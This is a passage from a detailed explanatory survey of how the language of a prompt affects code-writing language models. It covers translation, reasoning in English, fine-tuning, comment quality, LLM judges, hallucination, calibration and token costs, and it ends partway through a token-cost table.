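The language of a prompt can change a model's results for reasons other than how well the model understands it. On the hardest AtCoder problems, o3-mini solved 63.5% in Python with Japanese prompts and 50.3% with English ones. By the formula, misunderstanding could explain this gap only if o3-mini misunderstood at least 21% of the English descriptions. That should have lowered its C++ results too, but in C++ it solved 73.0% of the same problems with Japanese prompts and 72.5% with English ones.

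Contamination could favour Japanese, because people discuss solutions to AtCoder problems online in Japanese as well as in English. If a model's training text included a solution next to the Japanese problem statement, the model may reproduce that solution more easily from a Japanese prompt. The experiment used problems from contests 99 to 287 of a weekly series that had reached contest 374 by October 2024, so the newest date from about early 2023, more than a year before the release of GPT-4o. All of the problems could have been in the training text of every model in the study.

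In Python, o3-mini's advantage in Japanese also grew with difficulty, from 1 point at level A to 13 at level D. Memorization would produce this pattern, since remembered solutions help most on problems the model could not otherwise solve. But the advantage disappeared in C++, where memorized Japanese solutions should have helped at least as much because C++ is common in programming contests.

DeepSeek's results are also hard to explain by contamination. Chinese is not an official language of AtCoder, yet at level D DeepSeek solved 58.2% of problems in Chinese, 55.0% in Japanese and 52.9% in English. Chinese programmers may have posted solutions to AtCoder problems, but then contamination would not depend on an official version in that language. Contamination is still a plausible reason why official languages so often scored best. A more direct test would compare problems published before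 and after a model's training ended. If the advantage of official languages came from memory, it should shrink on the newer problems.

The wording of the prompts may matter as much as the language. According to Tokumasu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that small, realistic changes to English programming prompts, such as typing errors and paraphrases, consistently lowered the scores of several older code models. Translation also changes the wording of a prompt, which could partly explain the Chinese advantage in the Python tasks of Afrin and colleagues. Testing several paraphrases of each task in every language would show how much of a difference comes from wording, but Afrin and colleagues used only one version per language, as did Tokumasu and colleagues in their main comparison.

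## Do translation or reasoning in English remove the difference?

If a model misreads Turkish requests more often than English ones, a programmer can try giving it English instead. Separate software can translate the request, or the model can translate it before writing code. The request can also stay in Turkish while the model reasons in English. Developers who can change the model itself can also fine-tune it on examples in several languages or attach a component that handles many languages.

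Translation brings its own errors, so it only helps if they are rarer than the misunderstandings it prevents. Under the formula that multiplies the chance of understanding a request by the chance of solving it, the second factor cancels out, and translation pays off when:

chance that the translation keeps the meaning > chance of understanding Turkish ÷ chance of understanding English

The weaker of the two hypothetical models correctly interpreted 90% of Turkish requests and 98% of English ones. The ratio is 92%, so translating the requests into English would help as long as the translator spoiled fewer than nearly 8% of them. For the stronger model, with 98% and 99%, the limit is about 1%. Translation should therefore help most with small models and with languages that a model handles poorly. GPT-3's large improvement on Telugu school problems after machine translation was an extreme case.

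### Separate translation software

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024, *Exploring Multi-Lingual Bias of Large Code Models in Code Generation*) tried translation on the nine code-writing models that had done worse with Chinese instructions. One HumanEval task is to detect whether a bank account's balance ever falls below zero. DeepSeek-Coder 33B wrote a program that checks the balance after every transaction when given the English text. Its program from the Chinese text checked only the final balance and failed, although that text also includes the words "at any time".

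The team translated the Chinese instructions back into English in several ways. These are the average pass rates of the nine base models in Python:

| Instructions | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 31.8% |
| English, translated by the model itself | 12.0% |
| English, Google Translate, whole text at once | 33.7% |
| English, Google Translate, statement by statement | 36.0% |
| Original English | 37.3% |

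Google Translate closed about a third of the gap when it received the whole text and three quarters when it received one statement at a time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to text that mixes words with symbols, which translation tools handle badly. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of spoken programming questions in Indian languages, found the same problem, with Google Translate often dropping names from the code or turning a name such as "print_sum" into an ordinary phrase. If a function's name is dropped or changed, the tests cannot find the function and the program fails, however well the model understood the rest.

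The test favoured translation. ChatGPT had produced the Chinese instructions from the English ones, and two of the researchers had corrected them, so translating them back tends to restore the original wording. Requests that programmers write in Chinese from scratch have no English original.

Tokumasu and colleagues repeated the idea with newer models and harder problems. They had Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o translate the Japanese and Chinese versions into English and left the results unchecked, to imitate ordinary use. The table shows the median change in pass rate against the untranslated version, and how often the score rose. The larger models are again GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the smaller ones are Llama 3.1 and the two Qwen models:

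| Benchmark | Larger models | Score rose | Smaller models | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | −5.3 points | 10% of comparisons | +3.2 points | 83% |
| LeetCode | +6.2 points | 70% | +6.3 points | 85% |
| BigCodeBench | +2.4 points | 72% | +0.2 points | 56% |

On AtCoder, translation into Japanese, which is also an official language of the site, lowered scores by a median of 10.3 points for the larger models and 4.3 for the smaller ones. On LeetCode, the median gain was about 6 points with each of the three tools.

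These changes do not show whether translation removed the gap, because they leave out each model's score on the original English text. The next table adds that score for the problems that Google translated from Japanese. As before, the figures weight each difficulty level by its number of problems.

| Model | AtCoder: Japanese | AtCoder: Google's English | AtCoder: original English | LeetCode: Japanese | LeetCode: Google's English | LeetCode: original English |
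|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 75% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| o3-mini | 82% | 72% | 74% | 65% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 65% | 80% | 70% | 84% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 29% | 31% | 29% | 43% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 38% | 52% | 53% | 64% | 74% | 70% |

On AtCoder, four of the five models scored almost the same with Google's English translation as with the original English. Translating from Japanese therefore helped Llama and Qwen, which had done badly in Japanese, and hurt o3-mini, which had done better in Japanese than in English.

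On LeetCode, three models follow the same pattern, but o3-mini does not. Translation raised its score by only 2 points, leaving it 12 points below its English score, although DeepSeek recovered almost completely with the same translated text.

### Why did DeepSeek lose a quarter of its score?

DeepSeek-V3.2 is the exception on AtCoder. At level C, the second hardest, it solved 79.9% of the 189 problems with AtCoder's own English text and 78.8% with the Japanese text. With Google's English translation of the Japanese, it solved 54.5%. With the other five English translations, which used other tools or started from Chinese, it solved between 41.8% and 52.4%.

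Meaning lost in translation doesn't seem to explain all of DeepSeek's failures. GPT-4o solved 74.1% of the level C problems from the same Google translations, against 77.8% from the originals. That is about 140 problems, compared with DeepSeek's 103, so at least 37 of the problems that DeepSeek failed were translated well enough for another model to solve. Translation quality is an even less likely explanation for the results in the other direction. When GPT-4o translated the English problems into Japanese, it solved 79.9% of the translated problems and o3-mini solved 77.2%, but DeepSeek solved only 31.2%.

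DeepSeek may instead have remembered the official text from its training and lost that advantage when the wording changed. The problems are old enough to have been in its training data, and the size of the loss also fits this explanation. Compared with the original English, DeepSeek lost about 5 points at level A, 9 at level B, and more than 20 at levels C and D, where a remembered solution would help most.

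DeepSeek's results in low-resource languages count against this. It solved 79.9% of the level C problems in Bulgarian, the same as in the original English. The Bulgarian versions were DeepL translations that nobody had checked and that were not in its training text. Its lowest score in the five low-resource languages was 70.4%, in Finnish. A model that depended on remembering the English wording should have done badly in all five. DeepSeek might instead recognise a problem from its example inputs and outputs, which look the same in every language, but then it should have recognised Google's English version too.

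Neither interpretation explains why DeepSeek did so much better on problems machine-translated into Bulgarian than on those machine-translated into English. The most likely remaining cause is a difference in how Tokumasu and colleagues ran the translated problems, such as in the prompt layout, model version or settings. They ran DeepSeek from February to April 2026 and warn that they cannot guarantee that a company's model stayed the same throughout. Running the original and translated problems on the same day with the same settings would test this.

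Until someone does, the headline loss of 5.3 points for the larger models is weak evidence that translation harms them. Averaged over all levels, tools and source languages, translation into English lowered GPT-4o's score by 1 point, o3-mini's by 7 and DeepSeek's by 19. Much of o3-mini's drop only brought its score back down to its level in English.

### Are story-like problems harder to translate?

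Tokumasu and colleagues looked for the reason in the problems themselves. They suspected that AtCoder's stories are harder to translate than LeetCode's drier descriptions. They called a problem story-like if it met at least one of three conditions:

- Its subject is a particular person, place or thing, as in "Mr. Infinity has a string S", where "There is a string S" would do.
- It states the goal in terms of the story. One problem asks for the minimum possible sadness of a character called Snuke, when the program only has to find the smallest possible number.
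- It contains sentences that nobody needs in order to solve it, such as a remark about a company's annual sales.

Two of the researchers classified 50 of AtCoder's level D problems and all 32 of the hard LeetCode problems, with almost perfect agreement. They counted 37 of the AtCoder problems (74%) and 16 of the LeetCode problems (50%) as story-like. The paper's introduction gives 21.2% for LeetCode, which is impossible with 32 problems but matches 7 out of 33, so it may be left over from an earlier count.

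After translation, the larger models scored a median of 6.9 points lower on AtCoder's story-like problems than on its other problems, but a median of 3.4 points higher on LeetCode's story-like problems than on the rest. The researchers conclude that a story helps in short problems but hurts in long ones.

The samples are too small to support this. Only 13 of the AtCoder problems were not story-like, so each one is worth 7.7 points, more than the whole difference. The direction of the difference also changed with the translation tool. With DeepL's Japanese, the models solved 35.1% of the story-like problems and 19.2% of the others. The models also solved 45.9% of the story-like problems in Google's English but only 17.6% in DeepL's, which is puzzling because each model's scores on the two English versions of the full set of level D problems were within 6 points of each other.

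The analysis also lacks the scores on the same problems before translation, so it cannot show that translation damages stories more than other text. A better test would be to rewrite the same problems without the story and translate both versions. The researchers suggest shortening long problems in this way but did not try it.

### Letting the model translate

In the 2024 experiment, having the models do their own translation lowered the average pass rate by 62% in relative terms, compared with no translation. The smallest StarCoder model fell from 18.3% to 1.8%, and CodeLlama-34B from 41.5% to 29.3%. Wang and colleagues explain that these models had trained mostly on source code and translated badly. The models were also base models without instruction training, so some may not have produced a translation at all when asked.

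This result is specific to the models of its time. GPT-4o, a general instruction-trained model, solved 76% of AtCoder's problems whether it was given the Japanese text, its own English translation of that text, or the original English. It solved 77% with its own translations from Chinese, up from 75% with the Chinese text. But a model that rewrites a request can also add or omit details, as GPT-4o probably did on BigCodeBench.

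### Reasoning in English

A model can also read the request in its original language and write only its intermediate steps in English. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics problems in nine languages and compared three conditions: question and reasoning in English, question in another language with reasoning in English, and both in the other language. A drop from the first condition to the second shows trouble understanding the question, and a further drop to the third shows trouble reasoning in that language.

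The table gives results for the base version of Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on 20,000 examples of English reasoning. MATH-500 is a set of 500 school competition problems, and the AIME results combine the 2024 and 2025 contests.

| Language of the question | MATH-500: reasoning in English | MATH-500: reasoning in that language | AIME: reasoning in English | AIME: reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
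| English | 94.6% | | 42.3% | |
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% | 45.7% | 31.0% |
| Japanese | 93.2% | 77.6% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Thai | 91.6% | 77.4% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| Marathi | 89.8% | 45.6% | 42.0% | 5.0% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 3.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% | 24.7% | 0.3% |

When the model reasons in English, the gap almost disappears in French, Japanese and Thai, and it is small in Marathi. It remains large in Swahili, where the model still has to understand the question. Accuracy drops far more when the model reasons in the language of the question, especially on the harder contest problems, which need longer chains of steps.

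Larger models did not solve this. The team also tested versions of one model family with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the 32-billion version reasoning in any of the nine other languages did no better than the 7-billion version reasoning in English. When another model reasoned in the language of the question, 11.3% of its errors were failures to produce a proper answer, such as endless repetition, compared with 0.7% when it reasoned in English. Misreadings of the problem made up about the same share of errors either way, so reasoning in English does not fix them.

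*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) also found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question. But it attributes some wrong answers to the model's translation of the question into English, and argues that reasoning in the original language would probably have avoided them. Translating the question beforehand involves the same trade-off, but a model that translates as it reasons can still go back to the original text.

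Many models already reason in English without being asked, so the gaps seen in ordinary use are often those that reasoning in English has not removed. Getting these models to reason in another language is difficult. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models explicitly told to think in Bengali or Yoruba did so in less than a fifth of their sentences. A stronger method of forcing the language worked but often lowered accuracy, so a user who wants to check the model's steps in Bengali may get more wrong answers.

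The loss may be smaller on short programming tasks. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason entirely in Japanese. On most English tests, including the short Python tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, it scored close to comparable models that reason in English. It fell behind them on Japanese versions of science and mathematics tests, possibly because most of its training tasks were in English, with only the reasoning in Japanese. The two programming tests had English instructions, so they do not show how the model handles a Japanese request for code.

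A model can also do part of its reasoning in a programming language, by writing a short program that the computer runs to calculate the answer. *Towards Better Understanding of Program-of-Thought Reasoning in Cross-Lingual and Multilingual Environments* (2025) found that, on multilingual questions, models fine-tuned to work this way did better than models fine-tuned to reason in sentences. The calculation doesn't depend on the language of the question, but the model still has to turn a non-English question into the right program.

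### Changing the model

Developers can also work on the model's understanding directly. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 create 91,766 programming instructions with answers, and ChatGPT translate the instructions into Chinese. In a sample of 1,000 translations, the researchers judged 988 accurate. They then fine-tuned the nine base models on different mixtures and tested them again on the Python tasks:

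| Fine-tuning examples | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 31.8% | 5.5 points |
| English only | 47.8% | 42.8% | 5.0 points |
| Chinese only | 47.2% | 45.9% | 1.3 points |
| Half English, half Chinese | 48.3% | 45.5% | 2.8 points |
| Both versions of each instruction together | 49.5% | 46.6% | 2.8 points |

Fine-tuning on English examples alone raised both scores by about 11 points and left the gap almost unchanged. Chinese examples raised the English score nearly as much and closed most of the gap. This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning mostly in English contributes to the difference, since only the language of the instructions changed. The differences among the last three rows are fewer than four of the 164 tasks, too few to say which mixture is best. The models date from 2023, and Chinese is a high-resource language that some of them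 had already seen in training.

Barua and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 reasoning examples machine-translated from English. When reasoning in Telugu, which has less training text, the model then solved 15.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 3.3% after fine-tuning on 20,000 English examples. In French, Japanese and other high-resource languages, the larger English set worked slightly better. The higher Telugu score is still less than half the 34.0% that the model reached on Telugu questions when it reasoned in English.

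More technical training does not by itself reduce the difference between languages. A Qwen model trained on additional mathematical text in English and Chinese reasoned slightly better in English than a version without that training. However, its score on MATH-500 was much lower when it reasoned in French (21.2%, compared with 67.2%) and even in Chinese (39.8%, compared with 76.2%).

Li, Mishra and Mujumdar (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, added a multilingual encoder called LASER to an unchanged language model. LASER turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and its developers designed it to produce similar lists for translations of the same sentence. A small network, the projector, converts these numbers into input for the language model. The team trained the projector only on English examples, but it should also be able to handle a Hindi request, because the request produces nearly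 the same numbers as its English translation.

The encoder improved the code in several of the five languages tested (Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish). Developers don't have to collect examples in every language, but the method requires access to the model's internals, so programmers who use a commercial chatbot cannot apply it. The encoder may also lose exact details that programs depend on, such as a function name or a limit, because it turns each sentence into a list of numbers that captures its general meaning.

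### What a programmer can do

Results vary so much between models and tasks that testing is more reliable than following a general rule. The shop in Izmir could take 20 past tasks that have tests and run each one several times in Turkish and in English, with the same model, settings and instructions about the form of the answer. The tasks that the model solves in only one language show which language works better. If there are fewer than six such tasks, the difference could be due to chance even if they all favour English. The shop could also read a few of the failed programs, because errors such as a missing main function or a wrong file name call for clearer instructions rather than translation.

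Such a test will often find little difference for the strongest models of 2026, as the comparison of native and English instructions in Terminal-Bench-LILT suggests. Translation is more likely to be worthwhile for a small model that runs on the shop's own computer, or for a language like Swahili. In that case the prompt can include both the original and the translation, so that the model can check the translation against the original. This worked well in Kang and colleagues' experiment with Swahili mathematics problems.

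Technical terms and names from the code should stay as they are, whichever language surrounds them. *Lost in Transcription* gives an example of a Hindi sentence that keeps "order_id", "string", "lowercase" and "convert" in English. This prevents the errors that Google Translate made with "print_sum". Users of translation software can replace such names with placeholders before translating and put them back afterwards.

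Translating a request does not add requirements that it leaves out. "Sort these customer names alphabetically" is equally vague in Turkish and English, and a model may respond to either version by using Python's default sort order. A more useful request is "load_customers fonksiyonunun döndürdüğü adları Türk alfabesine göre sırala; ı harfi i'den önce gelir" (Sort the names that load_customers returns by the Turkish alphabet; ı comes before i). The programmer can then add a test with the names Çiğdem, Işıl and İpek, which will fail if the program does not follow this order.

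## Is the output less reliable when the request is not in English?

Even if a program passes its tests, the shop in Izmir may find it hard to read, change or explain to new staff. The staff may also ask the model questions that no test can check. The prompt language has little effect on the style and complexity of the code, but more on the comments and messages around it. A model's confidence is also a less reliable sign that its answer is right when the request is not in English, though the evidence for this comes from exam and general knowledge questions, not programming.

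### Warnings and complexity

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it and flag likely bugs and breaches of coding conventions. Afrin and colleagues ran several of them on the programs that the three 2024 models in their study wrote for the CoderEval tasks. For Python code from every model, the tool Flake8 gave significantly more warnings when the prompts were in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish or Italian than when they were in English. Pylint, a similar tool, did so in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language.

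Most of the extra warnings concerned formatting. In one example, the program from an Italian prompt had eight style warnings, compared with five for the program from the English prompt. Six of the eight were for things like long lines and trailing spaces, which an automatic formatter can mostly fix. Warnings about serious faults did not rise consistently. The paper mostly reports the direction of the differences, not their size. The sizes it gives for Claude on ClassEval ranged from −0.11 to 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is negligible.

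Tokumasu and colleagues counted Pylint warnings per line for English, Japanese and Chinese prompts. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap between the languages with the most and fewest warnings was at most about three warnings per 100 lines, which is less than one warning in a typical program from that study. A gap this small can still be statistically significant, because a test on thousands of programs can detect a difference too small for a programmer to notice.

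Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a program, which is one plus the number of decisions, such as "if" statements. For the same three models, the median complexity differed by at most one between prompt languages. Afrin and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 wrote simpler Python for Hindi, Spanish and Italian prompts than for English ones. But a simpler program may be incomplete. On the hardest AtCoder problems, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B had a median complexity of 5 with English prompts and 2 with Japanese ones, probably because the shorter programs it wrote for Japanese prompts left parts out.

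In Afrin and colleagues' comparison, Hindi prompts did not produce significantly more bugs in total than English prompts with any of the three models, in Python or in Java. Bug counts rose only in narrower categories, such as "major" bugs in Python for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek. Individual programs did have faults. In one from a Hindi prompt, both branches of an "if" did exactly the same thing. Afrin and colleagues conclude that Hindi prompts often produce riskier code, with more bugs, but their total counts do not support this as a general claim.

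### Which language the comments are in

In the same study, native speakers also checked the language of the comments in one run of each task. This table, calculated from their figures, leaves out programs without comments and gives the share of the rest whose comments were entirely in the prompt language:

| Code | Model | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | GPT-4o mini | 47% | 15% | 55% | 37% |
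| | DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 13% | 66% | 40% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 3% | 52% | 30% |
| Java | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 5% | 34% | 13% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 7% | 53% | 51% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 0% | 23% | 14% |

The other programs had comments in English or in a mixture of languages. Hindi prompts nearly always produced English comments, while the comment language for Spanish prompts was unpredictable. In every combination, text strings such as messages for users were more often in English than in the prompt language, although some came from the English part of the task. In Python, 19% of Claude's results for Chinese prompts had comments in one language and strings in another.

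Programmers can ask for comments and names in a particular language. When Afrin and colleagues asked the three models for Italian, none wrote any English comments. The instruction also changed how much the models commented. DeepSeek included comments in 90% of its programs, compared with 26% when the researchers instead translated the function's first line into Italian. But GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek sometimes translated the function's name too, despite being told to keep it. It is safer to ask for comments and messages in Italian and to say that names must stay as they are. The experiment was small, and although the paper reports a sample of 100 tasks, its percentages fit about 50 programs for each method.

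### Comments that are wrong

A comment that misdescribes the code is worse than one in the wrong language, because it can mislead the next person who changes the code. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Qualitative Investigation into LLM-Generated Multilingual Code Comments and Automatic Evaluation Metrics*, studied such errors in Chinese, Dutch, English, Greek and Polish. They took 500 files in each language from GitHub, removed a comment from each and had five models write a new one from the surrounding code. They also gave the models the first three tokens of the original comment, because otherwise the models wrote almost everything in English.

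Native speakers with programming experience rated all 12,500 comments. A comment was correct only if it contained all the information in the original, and partly correct if it had a small error such as a misspelling. An extended version of the study, *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives the ratings for each model. For all five together, they are:

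| Language | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Dutch | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Polish | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| Greek | 28% | 26% | 45% |
| Chinese | 12% | 41% | 48% |

The errors fall into 26 types, which cover mistakes in meaning, linguistic mistakes, faults typical of language models (such as repeating text or not stopping) and wrong comment formatting. Greek comments had 979 linguistic mistakes, about 15 times as many as the 66 in English. Chinese comments had only 17, none of them in grammar. Their errors were mostly in content, and they left out important details 413 times, compared with 19 times in English.

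Chinese's last place is surprising because it is one of the languages with the most training text. CodeQwen1.5, which was trained on Chinese as well as English, did best of the five models in Chinese but still got only 84 of 500 comments right. The study's design may explain part of this, because each language had different files and different raters. Chinese programmers may have put more information in their comments that can't be inferred from the code, and the raters may not have been equally strict. The models date from 2023 and 2024, have 7 to 8 billion parameters and had no instruction training, so current models should write much better comments in all five languages.

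### Scores and judges that miss the errors

Reading 12,500 comments and settling on the error types took 500 hours, so developers would like software to do the rating. BERTScore and similar measures compare a generated comment with the original. When Katzy and colleagues tested these measures, the scores of random token strings overlapped heavily with those of real comments, and the scores of correct comments overlapped with those of wrong ones. Chinese comments scored only a little below English ones, although native speakers had rated the Chinese comments far lower. Older measures that count shared words gave most random strings a score near zero, but they did not separate correct from wrong comments either.

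In the extended study, the team tried dozens of other models inside these measures and chose cut-off scores to sort comments into correct, partly correct and incorrect. Among the comments that BERTScore classed as correct, 1.4% of the English ones and 23.3% of the Greek ones were actually incorrect. Some of this difference was to be expected, because far more of the Greek comments were incorrect to begin with. But keeping only the comments that BERTScore classed as correct cut the error rate to about a sixth of its original level in English and only to about half in Greek.

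Many developers now use a second language model to judge the first one's output. Katzy and colleagues tested eight such judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with instructions translated into the language of the comments they rated. On a scale of agreement with human ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best judges reached 0.6 to 0.8, better than the other automatic methods. In Chinese, none reached 0.3. The judges were also poor at spotting language errors. One judge, a large Qwen model, returned blank ratings for more than 80% of Dutch prompts and 60% of Polish ones when instructed to reason step by step, but worked normally with other instructions.

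*CodeClarity*, a benchmark of code summaries in six natural languages, is more favourable to judges. It found their ratings steadier than word counts, which penalise languages whose words take many endings. Both findings can be true, since judges may do better than word counts and still miss many errors.

The judges in the Katzy study tended to be too strict in English and too lenient in the other languages, which can hide a difference in quality between languages. Suppose that 80 of 100 English comments and 60 of 100 Greek ones are good. A judge that wrongly rejects 8 good English comments and wrongly accepts 10 bad Greek ones would report 72% and 70%, so the gap would appear to be 2 points instead of 20. Checking the judge only against English ratings would not reveal its leniency in Greek. A team that relies on a judge therefore needs native speakers to rate a sample in each language.

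English scores are also weak evidence of how well a model works in other languages. CodeGemma wrote correct comments 81% of the time in English and 11% in Chinese, while CodeQwen1.5 did so 54% of the time in English and 17% in Chinese. A team that needed Chinese comments and chose by the English results would have picked the weaker model. The strongest recent models ranked similarly on the English and Turkish versions of Terminal-Bench, but a model's English score is still not a measure of how often it will fail on Turkish work.

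### The same question in two languages

A model can get the same score in two languages while getting different questions right in each. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes a model that scores 60% in both languages but, out of 100 questions, would get 40 wrong in one language and a completely different 40 wrong in the other, leaving only 20 right in both. Consistency does not imply accuracy either, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would be perfectly consistent.

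For programming, the closest measurement comes from *From Effectiveness to Efficiency*, in which models solved 12% of tasks in one prompt language but not the other. Some of those disagreements would also appear between two English wordings of the same task. Afrin and colleagues cite an earlier study of GitHub Copilot that found a 28% difference in correctness between equivalent descriptions.

In one of their examples, the task was to check whether a folder follows a certain storage format. The program from the English prompt checked that the required files and subfolders existed. The program from the Chinese prompt checked the files and the contents of one of them, but ignored the subfolders. Each program would accept some faulty folders that the other rejects, so two colleagues who asked in different languages could get conflicting results.

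Outside programming, some models answer much more consistently across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, while a Mistral model did so on 50.0%. These were political questions with no correct answer, so the figures may differ for technical questions.

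Developers can also train for consistency. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) has a model translate English questions into other languages, then trains its final answers in each language towards the combined answers in all of them. If most languages agree on a wrong answer, this could spread the error. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a more accurate model automatically becomes more consistent, and therefore compares methods separately on pairs of answers that are both correct, both incorrect, or one of each.

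Correct answers can differ between languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that many studies treat any difference between languages as an error, although health systems and expectations differ between countries. Software requirements can differ too. A request in Turkish to sort customers may reasonably call for Turkish alphabetical order, and one in English for English order. But a request to count the customers in a database should give the same number in every language.

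### Invented facts

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false or that nothing in their input supports. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) measured how often this happened in answers to questions about Wikipedia articles in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, hallucinated in up to 60% of its answers, and the rate was highest in Icelandic. Larger models generally hallucinated less, but the lower-resource languages had higher rates throughout. Software trained on artificial examples detected the hallucinations, so some of the difference between languages could come from weaker detection in Icelandic.

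*Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) tested everyday conversations and found more hallucination in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a benchmark for Indian languages, also counts replies in the wrong language. Small Gemma models often replied in English when instructed in English, and giving the instructions in the Indian language reduced this problem for most models.

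Among these studies, only Katzy and colleagues provide technical evidence. Their error count includes guesses that the code doesn't support. They found 406 such errors in 2,500 English comments, 630 in Polish, 664 in Dutch, 913 in Greek and 1,639 in Chinese. The same doubts about different files and raters apply. None of these studies measures how often a model uses a software function or package that doesn't exist, which would matter more to a programmer.

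### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A user who cannot check an answer may rely on how sure the model sounds, which is a good guide only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested this with translated MMLU questions. GPT-4o's rate of confidently worded wrong answers was 11% in English, the lowest of the languages tested, and 18% in Mandarin. The study describes this rate both as a share of all answers and as a share of confident answers, so the comparison between languages is more reliable than the exact figures.

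One model in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) had an accuracy of 65.6% in English and 36.1% in languages with non-Latin scripts. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 15.8 to 23.0 points. Its confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time in English and 66% of the time in the other languages. For another model, these figures were 71% and 52%, and guessing would give 50%. In those languages, a user who checked only the answers the second model was unsure of would hardly do better than one who checked answers at random.

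*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) also found that models were better calibrated in English than in the six other languages tested on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities were the most reliable measure of confidence, and asking a model to state its confidence as a number, such as a percentage, was the least reliable.

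Poor calibration also affects automatic systems that send every question to a small model and pass it on to a larger one only when the small model's confidence is low. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that confidence is generally less reliable outside English, and that examples in several languages can partly correct this. Such a system could keep the small model's wrong answer to a question in Turkish when it would have passed on the same question in English. None of these studies covers a model's confidence in programs it has written.

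### What tests can and cannot catch

Programmers can best address these concerns by running the code. A test can show whether a program puts Çiğdem before Deniz, for example, and the result does not depend on the language of the request or on the model's comments or confidence. If a model solves fewer tasks in Turkish, good tests can catch the extra failures, so programmers can try again instead of using faulty code.

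Tests reveal errors only in the situations they cover. Afrin and colleagues show two Java programs that check whether a list contains a given log output, a destination for a program's messages. If the list does not exist yet, the program from the English prompt returns "no", while the one from the Hindi prompt would crash. Both passed every test in the benchmark.

If the shop asks the same model to write both the program and its tests, a misread request can affect both. A model that sorts by first name when asked for "soyadına göre" (by surname) may also write a test that expects first-name order. An employee would catch the mistake by writing down the correct order for five customers by hand and comparing it with the program's output.

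Programmers often ask models for things that can't be tested by running them, such as advice on whether to store dates as text or an explanation of old code. Tests also don't catch incorrect comments in code.

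## What does the difference cost people who work in other languages?

People who work in Turkish or Hindi may pay for failed attempts that would have succeeded in English. Even when the model succeeds, the same request and reply may take more tokens than in English, which raises the price, slows the answer and leaves less room for the rest of the conversation. The extra cost is small for most programming in widely used languages, but it can be several times the English cost in languages with little digital text. There is less evidence on how language affects people learning to program with a model.

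### How tokens turn into money, time and lost context

For *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues counted the tokens in 2,000 sentences that people had translated into 200 languages, then divided each language's count by the English count to get what they called its premium. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time, Portuguese had a premium of 1.48. "Have a great day!" took five tokens, while "Tenha um ótimo dia!" took eight. Arabic had a premium of 3.04 and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15.05. Ahia and colleagues tested OpenAI's commercial service in 22 languages for *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023). They found that speakers of many languages paid more for poorer results, often in regions where the service was already less affordable.

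Providers usually charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for those it writes:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, applied this to an invented customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month. In English, each conversation has 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so each conversation costs $0.002 + $0.004 = $0.006, and a month of conversations costs $600, or 56,640 rupees at the exchange rate of 5 November 2026.

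In Marathi, the same text takes 1.82 times as many tokens, so the bill is 1.82 times as high. The table supplements the team's prices with the time GPT-4o would need to write a reply at an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second. It also adds, in the last row, the amount of English text that would carry the same content as a full context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once (128,000 for GPT-4o).

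| | English | Hindi | Marathi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per conversation | 1,200 | 1,890 | 2,180 | 6,010 |
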